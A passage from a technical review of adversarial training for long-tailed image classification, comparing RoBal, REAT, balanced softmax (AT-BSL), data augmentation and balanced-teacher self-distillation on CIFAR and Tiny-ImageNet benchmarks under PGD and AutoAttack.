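REAT's advantage over RoBal was clearest in medium-sized classes. Li and colleagues say that RoBal's loss concentrates on head and tail classes, and they found that its network assigned fewer adversarial examples to medium-sized classes. The loss's margins change smoothly with class size and don't single out medium-sized classes, so the cause is unclear. Neither study gives a table of robust accuracy by class. In 2025, Cho and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet analysed in depth why robustness falls further in tail classes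 than in head classes.

### Cosine classifiers and weak attacks

Li and colleagues also object to RoBal's cosine classifier. They argue that dividing by the vector lengths makes the gradient so small that PGD cannot find strong adversarial examples. This could distort both training and the robustness test.

There is strong evidence that the flaw inflates RoBal's PGD results. When Li and colleagues multiplied RoBal's scores by ten during the attack, its accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 46.0% to 41.3% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and from 36.1% to 30.6% at a ratio of 100. At every ratio, RoBal's reduced accuracy was below that of balanced softmax under ordinary PGD. Under AutoAttack, the two methods scored about the same. However, the flaw doesn't explain the gain that Wu and colleagues measured under AutoAttack.

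Larger scores strengthen PGD against some networks and weaken it against others. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, applied the same factor of ten to networks trained on balanced CIFAR-10. The scaling lowered the accuracy of GAIRAT, a defence that gives more weight to images near the decision boundary, from 53.8% to 43.9%. It weakened the attack on standard adversarial training, where accuracy rose from 46.7% to 52.6%. RoBal's drop therefore points to a problem with the scale of its scores.

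The limited range of cosines is a better explanation than a small gradient, which is unlikely to be the problem because PGD discards the gradient's size. Suppose a photograph of a truck has a cosine of 0.6 with truck, 0.4 with car and 0 with each of the other eight classes. Softmax on these raw values gives car a probability of 13% and each of those eight 9%. PGD then pushes towards car only 1.5 times as strongly as towards each unlikely class, and the eight together far outweigh car. If the cosines are first multiplied by ten, the push towards car is 55 times as strong as the push towards each unlikely class.

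*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) describes the same effect in networks trained with a high temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. These networks resisted ordinary PGD well, apparently because the attack's gradient pushed towards all the wrong classes at once, but they did not resist attacks aimed at a single class.

The same weakness could affect training. Wu and colleagues describe RoBal's training attack as using the direct outputs of the cosine operation, while its outer loss multiplies the cosines by ten. If those outputs are the raw cosines, the network trains against an attack that is poor at choosing its target.

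*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) offers a serious argument on the other side. It introduced the cosine classifier into adversarial training partly to strengthen the training attack. With an ordinary layer, PGD partly changes the length of the feature vector, which cannot change the prediction if the layer has no bias terms. The cosine classifier removes the length, so PGD targets only the angle and should need fewer steps.

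Their derivation assumes that one wrong class has a much higher probability than the others. Unscaled cosines rarely allow this. With ten classes, even a cosine of 1 with one class and −1 with all the others gives that class a probability of only 45%. Normalising the vectors may well help the attack, but only if the cosines are then scaled up enough to make one wrong class much more probable than the rest.

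Pang and colleagues' results on balanced CIFAR-10 also suggest that PGD exaggerated the benefit. Adding their method to standard adversarial training raised accuracy by 5.4 points under PGD-20, but only 3.2 under FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and 0.5 under an attack on the network's features. With TRADES, the gain was 5.5 points under PGD-20 but disappeared under FAB.

On long-tailed data, Yue and colleagues found that adding a cosine classifier to balanced softmax raised accuracy under PGD from 31.9% to 34.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 29.5% to 28.4%. This fits the claim that the cosine classifier harms training, but it doesn't show that a weak training attack is the cause. Li and colleagues changed the scale only when testing finished networks. Training RoBal with scaled cosines in the inner loss would test the claim directly.

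## Balanced softmax alone and data augmentation, 2024

Yue and colleagues examined which components of RoBal matter and concluded that balanced softmax alone gives about the same robust accuracy as the full method in roughly half the training time. They then added data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, and reached 37.15% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10-LT, compared with 30.49% for RoBal. Different training settings account for part of this difference, and the combined method works less well on datasets with more classes.

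### RoBal, component by component

The experiment started with plain adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, then added RoBal's components one at a time. AT-BSL is adversarial training with the balanced softmax loss, here with an ordinary final layer. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch | GPU memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
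| Plain adversarial training | 54.91 | 28.05 | 26.75 | 21 | 946 |
| AT-BSL | 70.21 | 31.91 | 29.48 | 21 | 946 |
| AT-BSL, cosine classifier | 71.99 | 34.73 | 28.43 | 22 | 946 |
| AT-BSL, cosine classifier, TRADES penalty | 69.31 | 34.87 | 28.64 | 39 | 1,722 |
| Full RoBal, with class-dependent margin | 70.34 | 35.93 | 29.54 | 39 | 1,722 |

Under AutoAttack, full RoBal was 2.79 points more accurate than plain adversarial training, and balanced softmax alone accounted for 2.73 of those points. Adding the cosine classifier then lowered accuracy, and the last two components only made up for that loss. The TRADES penalty accounted for nearly all the extra time and memory. With WideResNet-34-10, AT-BSL reached 30.21% and took 162 seconds per epoch, while RoBal reached 30.49% and took 309 seconds.

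The rows don't isolate the components perfectly, because the cosine classifier came with RoBal's uniform margin and the TRADES penalty came with a stronger frequency correction (1.5 instead of 1).

On CIFAR-100-LT, the effect of each component also depended on the others. Balanced softmax raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 13.91% to 16.35%. Adding the cosine classifier cut it to 13.14%, below plain adversarial training, and adding the TRADES penalty cut it to 12.87%. The class-dependent margin then raised it to 16.42%. This margin had added almost nothing in Wu and colleagues' own experiments on CIFAR-10-LT, but here it added more than three points for a network with a cosine classifier. AT-BSL reaches about the same accuracy without the margin or the cosine classifier.

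### The AT-BSL training loop

Yue and colleagues apply balanced softmax only in the outer loss, so the attack itself takes no account of class frequency. With their main settings, training runs as follows:

1. Count the training images $n_j$ in each class $j$ and set the class's bias to $b_j = \tau_b \log n_j$. The standard strength is $\tau_b = 1$.
2. Draw a batch of 128 images and apply any data augmentation.
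3. Attack each image $x$ with label $y$ using ten PGD steps of 2/255 within the budget of 8/255. These steps raise the ordinary cross-entropy of the uncorrected scores and produce $x'$.
4. Compute the scores $z_j$ for $x'$ and the corrected loss
$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y+b_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+b_j}} .$$
5. Update the network's parameters to lower this loss, then return to step 2. Continue for 100 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 75 and 90.
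6. At test time, predict the class with the highest $z_j$, without the bias.

Augmentation has to come before the attack. When Yue and colleagues reversed the order, the image transformations disrupted the perturbations and made the attack much less effective.

They also varied the strength $\tau_b$ from 0, which is plain adversarial training, to 2. On CIFAR-10-LT, robust accuracy depended strongly on $\tau_b$ and was highest at 1, the value that Bayes' rule gives. Doubling the strength to 2 raises the assumed ratio of aeroplanes to trucks from 50 to 2,500. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT was less sensitive, and a lower imbalance ratio may explain this. At a ratio of 10, which Wu and colleagues used for that dataset, the same change in $\tau_b$ shifts the scores only about 60% as far.

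### A learning-rate error that hid overfitting

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the network's parameters. Wu and colleagues describe a schedule for RoBal that starts the rate at 0.1 and divides it by ten at epochs 60 and 75. They evaluated the network after the 80th and final epoch. They did not use early stopping, which keeps an earlier checkpoint when later training makes the network worse.

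Yue and colleagues found that RoBal's published code instead multiplies the learning rate by 0.1 at every epoch after the 60th and by 0.01 at every epoch after the 75th. The rate falls to $10^{-16}$ by epoch 75 and $10^{-26}$ by epoch 80. Updates this small are far below the precision with which networks normally store their parameters, so training effectively stops soon after epoch 60. The code therefore works much like early stopping, even though it always keeps the final network.

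When they trained RoBal with the schedule described in the paper, its test accuracy under PGD-20 fell steadily after the first drop in the learning rate. This is robust overfitting, in which the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint and at the best one, chosen by PGD-20 accuracy.

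| Method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last | WideResNet, best | WideResNet, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 25.76 | 24.23 | 27.07 | 24.94 |
| RoBal | 29.54 | 25.63 | 30.49 | 25.71 |
| REAT | 32.20 | 28.61 | 33.20 | 26.66 |
| AT-BSL | 31.78 | 26.97 | 32.80 | 26.45 |
| AT-BSL with augmentation | 34.24 | 33.44 | 37.15 | 35.11 |

Methods that correct for class frequency lost the most accuracy between the best and last checkpoints. On WideResNet, AT-BSL's lead over plain adversarial training shrank from 5.7 points to 1.5. One likely reason is that balanced softmax gives more influence to rare classes, whose few images are the easiest to memorise. In Cho and colleagues' runs, AT-BSL's accuracy on trucks under PGD-20 fell from 22.0% to 8.7%, about twice the average drop over all classes.

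The error probably did not give RoBal an unfair advantage in its original comparison. In 2021, Wu and colleagues reported 28.15% under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training at its last epoch. Yue and colleagues got 27.66% from the best checkpoint with nearly the same settings, so the 2021 baseline also shows little sign of overfitting and may have used the same schedule.

### Seven kinds of augmentation

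Data augmentation is a common remedy for overfitting. Yue and colleagues added seven methods to AT-BSL:

- MixUp blends two images and their labels.
- Cutout blanks out a patch of the image.
- CutMix fills a patch with part of another image.
- AugMix blends several altered copies of one image.
- AutoAugment applies combinations of transformations that an automatic search selected.
- RandAugment applies random transformations from a fixed pool.
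- TrivialAugment applies one random transformation at a random strength.

All seven reduced robust overfitting, and all seven raised robust accuracy at the best checkpoint. These are the results for ResNet-18 at an imbalance ratio of 50:

| Augmentation | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 68.89 | 35.27 | 31.78 |
| MixUp | 65.82 | 38.05 | 32.92 |
| Cutout | 65.12 | 36.68 | 33.35 |
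| CutMix | 64.54 | 37.86 | 32.83 |
| AugMix | 67.12 | 35.95 | 32.51 |
| TrivialAugment | 67.14 | 37.75 | 32.62 |
| AutoAugment | 71.63 | 37.78 | 33.69 |
| RandAugment | 70.86 | 37.94 | 34.24 |

Only AutoAugment and RandAugment also improved clean accuracy. RandAugment's gain is well established, since Yue and colleagues averaged 34.12% with it and 31.65% without it over five runs, with standard deviations of about half a point. The smallest gains in the table, such as AugMix's 0.7 points, could be chance. The gains from MixUp, CutMix and TrivialAugment were also much larger under PGD than under AutoAttack.

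Specialised augmentation did no better. CUDA, which chooses a separate augmentation strength for each class in long-tailed data, reached 31.49% under AutoAttack. IDBH, a scheme designed using balanced data and introduced in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023), reached 31.24%. Both results are slightly below AT-BSL without any of these methods.

RandAugment helped at every imbalance ratio:

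| Imbalance ratio | Clean, AT-BSL | Clean, with RandAugment | AutoAttack, AT-BSL | AutoAttack, with RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.29 | 79.00 | 39.12 | 40.56 |
| 20 | 71.89 | 75.84 | 36.74 | 37.78 |
| 50 | 68.89 | 70.86 | 31.78 | 34.24 |
| 100 | 62.03 | 66.85 | 28.01 | 30.00 |

The robustness gain was larger at ratios of 50 and 100 than at 10 and 20. RandAugment added only 1.0 point with 80 epochs instead of 100, and only 1.1 points with batches of 64 images. Yue and colleagues suggest that a network needs longer to learn from more varied images. The augmentation adds almost no time per epoch.

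### Augmentation with other training methods

Yue and colleagues say that augmentation improves robustness "with few exceptions" across adversarial training methods. This is true on CIFAR-100-LT, but with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT, augmentation made five of the nine methods they tested less robust. The table gives the change under AutoAttack, in percentage points, for seven of the nine methods. They used RandAugment for the first column and AutoAugment for the others.

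| Method | CIFAR-10-LT, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10-LT, WideResNet | CIFAR-100-LT, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100-LT, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | +0.14 | +4.57 | +3.60 | +3.84 |
| TRADES | −0.14 | +2.05 | +0.53 | +1.61 |
| MART | −0.96 | −1.29 | +1.17 | +1.28 |
| AWP | −0.80 | −2.25 | +0.76 | +1.04 |
| RoBal | +0.52 | +1.38 | +1.62 | +1.76 |
| REAT | −0.36 | +2.54 | +1.94 | +2.16 |
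| AT-BSL | +2.46 | +4.35 | +2.93 | +3.39 |

Robust overfitting explains some of this pattern. AWP lost less than a point between its best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10-LT, so augmentation had little overfitting to prevent and mainly made the training images harder. But REAT, which uses the same balanced softmax as AT-BSL, overfitted badly with ResNet-18 and still gained nothing from RandAugment.

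Cho and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-LT. AutoAugment raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.7% to 18.7% for AT-BSL and from 15.8% to 19.4% for REAT, but only from 16.8% to 17.1% for RoBal. These results confirm that augmentation helps on this dataset, but they do not show that AT-BSL benefits more than REAT.

### The diversity hypothesis

Yue and colleagues propose that augmentation works by making the training images more diverse, which lets the network learn richer features. This is plausible for rare classes, which have few images. Over 100 epochs, a network trains on each of the 100 truck photographs 100 times, and stronger augmentation makes those repetitions less alike. With RandAugment, AT-BSL became more robust in almost every class, with the largest gains in the five smallest.

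To test the hypothesis, they changed RandAugment's pool of 14 transformations, which includes rotation, shearing and changes in brightness. They first tried the transformations one at a time. Only the change in contrast improved robust accuracy, and three others made it much worse: Solarize, which inverts the brighter pixels; AutoContrast, which stretches the range of brightness; and Equalize, which evens out the distribution of brightness. They then drew five random pools of each size they tested, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose as the pools grew.

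Distortion could partly explain this. If the pool contains only Solarize, the network rarely or never trains on images that look like the test images. A larger pool makes any one distortion less frequent, so accuracy could rise even if variety itself had no benefit.

A further experiment is harder to explain this way. When Yue and colleagues removed the three harmful transformations, leaving 11 in the pool, accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.12%. It rose to 32.5–32.8% with one of the three put back, 33.0–33.5% with two, and 34.24% with all three. Transformations that were harmful alone therefore helped in a varied mixture.

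Li and Spratling had already run a better-controlled test on balanced CIFAR-10. They measured a transformation's hardness by how much it lowered a trained network's robust accuracy on test images. They then chose transformations of roughly equal hardness and varied only the number in the pool, from zero to ten. Larger pools reduced robust overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy at the end of training. This supports the diversity hypothesis but also shows that the benefit does not depend on a long tail.

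### Images from a diffusion model

Yue and colleagues also added variety with generated images. They trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on CIFAR-10-LT and produced 100,000 images for each class. Adding these images to AT-BSL raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack to 39.48%, more than five points higher than with RandAugment.

This exceeds Li, Xu and Zhang's experimental upper bound of 37.75%, but that bound applies only to a fixed number of images. The generated images increase that number and make the class sizes more equal, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

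The recipe follows *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). *Better Diffusion Models* found AutoAugment, RandAugment and similar methods less effective for robustness on balanced CIFAR-10, particularly when the training set included generated images. Yue and colleagues do not report results for a network trained with both these methods and generated images, so it is unclear whether their gains would add up on long-tailed data.

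### Comparison with balanced data

Yue and colleagues call their augmentation result unexpected because earlier studies on balanced data found that augmentation alone did not improve robustness. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that Cutout and MixUp, even when combined with early stopping, only matched early stopping alone.

By 2024 the evidence on data augmentation had changed. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined augmentation with weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the network's parameters instead of their latest values. With weight averaging, models trained with CutMix were about three points more robust than those trained with ordinary random cropping. They argue that averaging works best when successive checkpoints stay equally robust, and that augmentation helps keep them so.

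Li and Spratling then obtained gains without weight averaging. Their results allow a direct comparison of the same augmentations on balanced and long-tailed data. Each figure is the percentage-point change in accuracy under AutoAttack, measured at the best checkpoint. The networks compared are closely related and have 18 layers.

| Augmentation | Balanced CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-LT |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | +0.97 | +1.57 |
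| CutMix | +1.52 | +1.05 |
| AutoAugment | +0.94 | +1.91 |
| TrivialAugment | +0.62 | +0.84 |
| IDBH | +2.53 | −0.54 |

The differences between the columns are too small and inconsistent to support a sharp contrast between balanced and long-tailed data. IDBH, the best method on balanced data, gave no improvement on CIFAR-10-LT. Its augmentations may have been too hard or not hard enough for the new task, since Li and Spratling found that the best hardness depends heavily on the network. With a much narrower network, AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points.

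### Where the lead over RoBal comes from

The headline comparison is between RoBal at 30.49% and AT-BSL with AutoAugment at 37.15%, both with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10-LT. RoBal used its original settings: five attack steps in training, 64 images per batch and 80 epochs. AT-BSL used ten steps, 128 images and 100 epochs, with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Yue and colleagues also trained AT-BSL with RoBal's settings, which makes it possible to split the lead into three parts:

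| Network | AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|
| RoBal, original settings | 30.49 | – |
| AT-BSL, RoBal's settings | 30.21 | −0.28 |
| AT-BSL, new settings | 32.80 | +2.59 |
| AT-BSL, new settings, AutoAugment | 37.15 | +4.35 |

About two thirds of the 6.66 points come from augmentation and the rest from the training settings. Replacing RoBal with balanced softmax reduced the computation needed for training but did not improve robustness. With ResNet-18 and RandAugment, the lead was 4.70 points, and settings and augmentation contributed almost equally.

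Balanced softmax makes a much bigger difference when compared with plain adversarial training. Under the new settings, plain training reached 27.07%. Balanced softmax alone raised this to 32.80%, AutoAugment alone to 31.64%, and the two together to 37.15%, a gain nearly equal to the sum of their separate gains. Balanced softmax added only 2.6 points under RoBal's settings, compared with 5.7 under the new ones, which improved AT-BSL but slightly lowered the accuracy of plain training.

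RoBal also improves with tuning. Yue and colleagues searched for its best settings on ResNet-18 and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.54% to 31.61%, nearly equal to AT-BSL's five-run average of 31.65%. Retraining RoBal with AT-BSL's settings gave 31.26%.

The paper reports no results for a retuned RoBal on WideResNet or with augmentation. RoBal with AutoAugment reached 31.87% on WideResNet, but that run seems to have used RoBal's original settings. REAT is a fairer comparison because its settings differed from AT-BSL's only in the number of epochs. With AutoAugment, REAT reached 35.74%, 1.4 points below AT-BSL.

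### Datasets with more classes

On Tiny-ImageNet-LT, accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.37% with plain adversarial training, 11.83% with AT-BSL and 12.73% with AT-BSL and RandAugment. Balanced softmax therefore added less than half a point. Yue and colleagues call both balanced softmax and augmentation crucial on this dataset, but these results support a weaker claim.

RoBal reached 8.98%, below plain adversarial training. Cho and colleagues also found RoBal below plain adversarial training, but by a smaller gap, 10.44% against 10.98%. Both results may understate RoBal's performance, since Wu and colleagues had not published settings for this dataset. In the same runs, AT-BSL reached 11.85% and MART, which ignores class frequency, reached 11.94%.

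On CIFAR-100-LT, AWP was clearly more robust on average than AT-BSL without augmentation, even though AWP does not correct for imbalance. Each cell gives the clean accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack that Yue and colleagues measured.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, AutoAugment | WideResNet | WideResNet, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 41.53 / 18.61 | 41.07 / 19.37 | 45.66 / 20.56 | 45.27 / 21.60 |
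| AT-BSL | 45.59 / 15.97 | 48.39 / 18.90 | 50.04 / 18.04 | 53.08 / 21.43 |

AutoAugment nearly closed the gap, but AWP with AutoAugment still had the highest robust accuracy on both networks. AT-BSL had much higher clean accuracy, so attacks overturned a larger share of its correct answers. The comparison does not include a network trained with both AWP and balanced softmax, so it does not show whether their benefits would combine.

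Cho and colleagues also found AWP ahead of AT-BSL in their ResNet-18 runs, with 18.6% accuracy under AutoAttack against 15.7%. That lead comes from the more common classes. On the ten rarest, AT-BSL was more accurate both on clean images and under PGD-20.

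## Learning from a teacher trained on balanced data, 2025

Balanced softmax changes how strongly a network favours each class, but it adds no information about what rare classes look like under attack. Cho and colleagues added guidance from a teacher network trained on a dataset with equal numbers of images per class. The teacher's predictions guided a student network as it trained on the full long-tailed dataset. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, the student correctly classified 36.9% of trucks under PGD-20, compared with 22.0% for adversarial training with balanced softmax alone (AT-BSL). The paper's abstract reports a larger gain of 20.3 points, which depends mostly on when training stops.

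### Rare classes after balanced softmax

Cho and colleagues retrained RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL, which all include balanced softmax, and measured their accuracy on trucks separately. The table gives results for ResNet-18 at the checkpoint with the highest overall accuracy under PGD-20. The last column gives the share of correctly classified trucks that the model misclassified under attack.

| Method | Clean, all | Clean, trucks | PGD-20, all | PGD-20, trucks | Truck answers overturned |
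|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.71 | 12.7 | 29.30 | 1.0 | 92% |
| AT-BSL | 68.43 | 63.2 | 35.87 | 22.0 | 65% |
| REAT | 68.34 | 69.5 | 35.98 | 29.1 | 58% |
| RoBal | 70.54 | 70.4 | 35.33 | 33.1 | 53% |

With AT-BSL, clean accuracy on trucks was 5 points below the average over all classes, but robust accuracy was 14 points below. With balanced softmax, the network learned to recognise most trucks, but attacks could change its correct answers on trucks more easily than those on other classes.

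PGD exaggerates the robustness of RoBal, which seems to have nearly closed the gap. RoBal's overall accuracy was 6.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a drop of 3.6 points for AT-BSL. Cho and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for all classes together. RoBal also did badly on the rare classes of the other datasets. On the ten rarest classes of CIFAR-100-LT, it reached 8.0% under PGD-20, while REAT reached 11.4% and AT-BSL 12.4%. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* reports a slightly higher accuracy for RoBal than for balanced softmax on the same dataset, 18.1% versus 17.1%, but averages over the 80 rarest classes.

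### Distillation

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. Its usual purpose is to transfer knowledge from large models to smaller ones, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). In adversarial distillation, a robust teacher's predictions on clean images guide the student's adversarial training. Cho and colleagues call their method self-distillation because the teacher and student have the same architecture.

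The student's loss on an attacked image $x'$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BSL}\big(f(x'),y\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}\big(f(x'),f_B(x)\big).$$

The first term is balanced softmax. The second compares the student's output $f(x')$ on the attacked image with the teacher's output $f_B(x)$ on the clean original, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The usual choice for $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

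$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = \sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{p_j},$$

where $q_j$ is the teacher's probability for class $j$ and $p_j$ is the student's. Its gradient with respect to the student's score for class $j$ is $p_j - q_j$, so training raises scores that are too low compared with the teacher's and lowers those that are too high.

The teacher might give a clean photograph of a truck probabilities of 0.6 for truck, 0.3 for car and 0.02 for aeroplane, while the student under attack gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The distillation term then raises the truck and car scores and lowers the aeroplane score. Training on the label alone would lower the car score too, even though trucks resemble cars. If the student's probability for truck later reaches 0.95, the distillation term lowers the truck score, which makes the student less likely to memorise the image.

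The two terms also have compatible aims, because both train the student's uncorrected scores to suit data with equal class frequencies.

### Building the subset and training both networks

The balanced subset contains $\gamma n_{\min}$ images per class, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the rarest class. Cho and colleagues set $\gamma$ to half the imbalance ratio, which makes every class half as large as the most common one:

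$$\gamma n_{\min} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n_{\max}}{n_{\min}}\cdot n_{\min} = \frac{n_{\max}}{2}.$$

On CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, $\gamma$ is 25 and each class has 2,500 images. Training then runs as follows:

1. Draw 2,500 images per class. This discards half of the 5,000 aeroplanes and repeats each of the 100 trucks about 25 times.
2. Train the teacher on this subset for 30 epochs with plain adversarial training, in batches of 32 images.
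3. Freeze the teacher and start a student with new random parameters.
4. Draw a batch of 128 images from the full long-tailed dataset and attack them with ten PGD steps against the student.
5. Update the student on the combined loss, and repeat steps 4 and 5 for 100 epochs.

Despite its name, the subset is larger than the original dataset, with 25,000 entries instead of about 14,000, but at most about 10,800 of them are different images. Only the aeroplane and car classes lose any images. The other eight classes repeat theirs, and each image appears on average between 1.2 times (birds) and 25 times (trucks).

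Training the teacher uses about half as many attacked images as training the student. To check whether this extra training explained the gain, Cho and colleagues trained the competing methods on CIFAR-100-LT for 200 epochs instead of 100. AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 15.7% to 14.6%, and its accuracy on the ten rarest classes under PGD-20 fell from 12.4% to 9.7%. REAT also got worse, while RoBal barely changed.

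### Results on three datasets

The imbalance ratio was 50 for CIFAR-10-LT and 10 for CIFAR-100-LT and Tiny-ImageNet-LT. Each cell gives overall clean accuracy, overall accuracy under AutoAttack and rare-class accuracy under PGD-20, all at the best checkpoint. The rare classes are trucks in CIFAR-10-LT, the last ten classes of CIFAR-100-LT and the last 20 of Tiny-ImageNet-LT.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | Tiny-ImageNet-LT |
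|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 51.69 / 30.35 / 0.2 | 40.46 / 18.58 / 8.5 | 32.28 / 11.27 / 5.6 |
| RoBal | 70.54 / 28.83 / 33.1 | 44.27 / 16.78 / 8.0 | 35.25 / 10.44 / 4.4 |
| REAT | 68.34 / 32.45 / 29.1 | 45.73 / 15.82 / 11.4 | 38.37 / 11.99 / 12.6 |
| AT-BSL | 68.43 / 32.27 / 22.0 | 45.38 / 15.73 / 12.4 | 38.38 / 11.85 / 13.0 |
| Student of the balanced teacher | 70.81 / 34.32 / 36.9 | 46.13 / 18.73 / 17.9 | 38.44 / 12.57 / 16.0 |

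The student was the most accurate in every column. The most informative comparison is with AT-BSL, which uses the same balanced softmax loss as the student. Under AutoAttack, distillation added 2.1 points on CIFAR-10-LT, 3.0 on CIFAR-100-LT and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet-LT. The gains were larger under PGD-20 (3.0, 4.4 and 1.6 points), so the rare-class gains would probably also shrink under AutoAttack.

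On CIFAR-100-LT, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 0.15 points higher than AWP's, but its accuracy on the rarest classes was more than twice AWP's. When Cho and colleagues divided the 100 classes into ten groups by size, the student was the most robust in every group except the one with the most common classes, where RoBal was.

The rare-class result on CIFAR-100-LT is unlikely to be due to chance. Over five runs, the student averaged 17.84% accuracy under PGD-20, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. Cho and colleagues did not report repeated runs of the methods they compared it with.

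### Why a weak teacher helps

The teacher is a poor classifier overall. These are the best-checkpoint results on CIFAR-100-LT:

| Network | Clean, all | PGD-20, all | Clean, ten rarest | PGD-20, ten rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 44.27 | 19.67 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| REAT | 45.73 | 18.22 | 32.2 | 11.4 |
| AT-BSL | 45.38 | 18.04 | 33.1 | 12.4 |
| Balanced teacher | 35.71 | 14.94 | 34.6 | 14.1 |
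| Student | 46.13 | 22.42 | 38.9 | 17.9 |

The balanced teacher has the lowest overall accuracy but beats RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL on the rarest classes. It is almost as robust on these classes as on average. Cho and colleagues also tried the other three networks as teachers, and the balanced one produced the best student. They conclude that a teacher's robustness on rare classes matters more than high overall accuracy.

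The student doesn't need the teacher's help on common classes, because it has the correct labels and all the images that the subset leaves out. However, it also beats the teacher by 3.8 points under attack on the rarest classes, so it must gain something beyond the teacher's own robustness. Protection against robust overfitting is a likely source of this gain. Between the best and last checkpoints, the student's overall accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 0.6 points, while AT-BSL's fell by 2.7. In 2026, *Posterior Mismatch Matters* also attributed poor robustness on rare classes partly to labels that assign each image to one class with full confidence.

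The comparison of teachers doesn't isolate the effect of balance, because the balanced teacher trained for 30 epochs and the others for 100. Longer training may have made the other teachers too confident on the training images. Testing an AT-BSL teacher trained for 30 epochs would help separate the effect of balance from that of training length.

A further experiment by Cho and colleagues, which varied both $\gamma$ and the distillation weight $\alpha$, suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on repeating images. At $\alpha=20$, the highest weight tested, the student reached 18.0% accuracy on the rarest classes under PGD-20 with the usual subset of 250 images per class. It reached 14.9% with $\gamma=1$, which gives only 50 images per class and repeats none. These appear to be final-checkpoint figures, and AT-BSL's final checkpoint reached 9.1%. The larger subset also gives the teacher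 more updates per epoch and more distinct images of common classes, so repetition may not explain the whole difference between 14.9% and 18.0%.

The weight $\alpha$ mattered more than the subset's size. With the usual subset, raising $\alpha$ from its lowest tested value to its highest increased accuracy on the rarest classes from 11.4% to 18.0%.

### The 20.3-point gain

The abstract reports that the method improved rare-class accuracy under PGD by 20.3 points on CIFAR-10-LT, 7.1 on CIFAR-100-LT and 3.8 on Tiny-ImageNet-LT. These are the student's gains over the strongest competing method at the final checkpoint. At the best checkpoints, the gains are 3.8, 5.5 and 3.0 points.

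The difference is largest on CIFAR-10-LT because the other methods lose so much accuracy on trucks late in training. The table gives truck accuracy under PGD-20.

| Method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, last | WideResNet-34-10, best | WideResNet-34-10, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBal | 33.1 | 15.9 | 22.8 | 5.7 |
| REAT | 29.1 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 3.6 |
| AT-BSL | 22.0 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 4.3 |
| Student of the balanced teacher | 36.9 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 12.7 |

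With ResNet-18, RoBal lost 17.2 points between the two checkpoints and the student lost 0.7, a difference that accounts for 16.5 points of the 20.3-point gap. Stopping RoBal earlier would have removed most of the gap without a teacher. RoBal's published code, which contains a learning-rate error, would probably also have produced a final network that did better on trucks.

The final checkpoint still has some practical relevance, because choosing the best checkpoint requires images that the network has not trained on, and it is hard to set any aside from a class with only 100. A method that stays robust to the end of training does not need these extra images.

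However, distillation does not reliably prevent robust overfitting. With the larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the student's accuracy on trucks fell from 33.7% to 12.7%, and its overall accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 36.0% to 29.1%.

The 3.8-point lead at the best checkpoint is also uncertain, because it comes from 1,000 test images of trucks and the sampling error of such a difference is about two points. However, PGD probably overstates RoBal's robustness, so the true lead could be larger. The lead over AT-BSL is much clearer, at about 15 points on both networks.

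### Overlap with data augmentation

Data augmentation, which Yue and colleagues had already combined with balanced softmax, gives much of the same benefit on CIFAR-100-LT. Cho and colleagues report these best-checkpoint results for ResNet-18:

| Method | AutoAttack, all | Clean, ten rarest | PGD-20, ten rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-BSL | 15.73 | 33.1 | 12.4 |
| AT-BSL with RandAugment | 18.58 | 34.7 | 16.8 |
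| AT-BSL with AutoAugment | 18.66 | 34.2 | 16.4 |
| Student | 18.73 | 38.9 | 17.9 |
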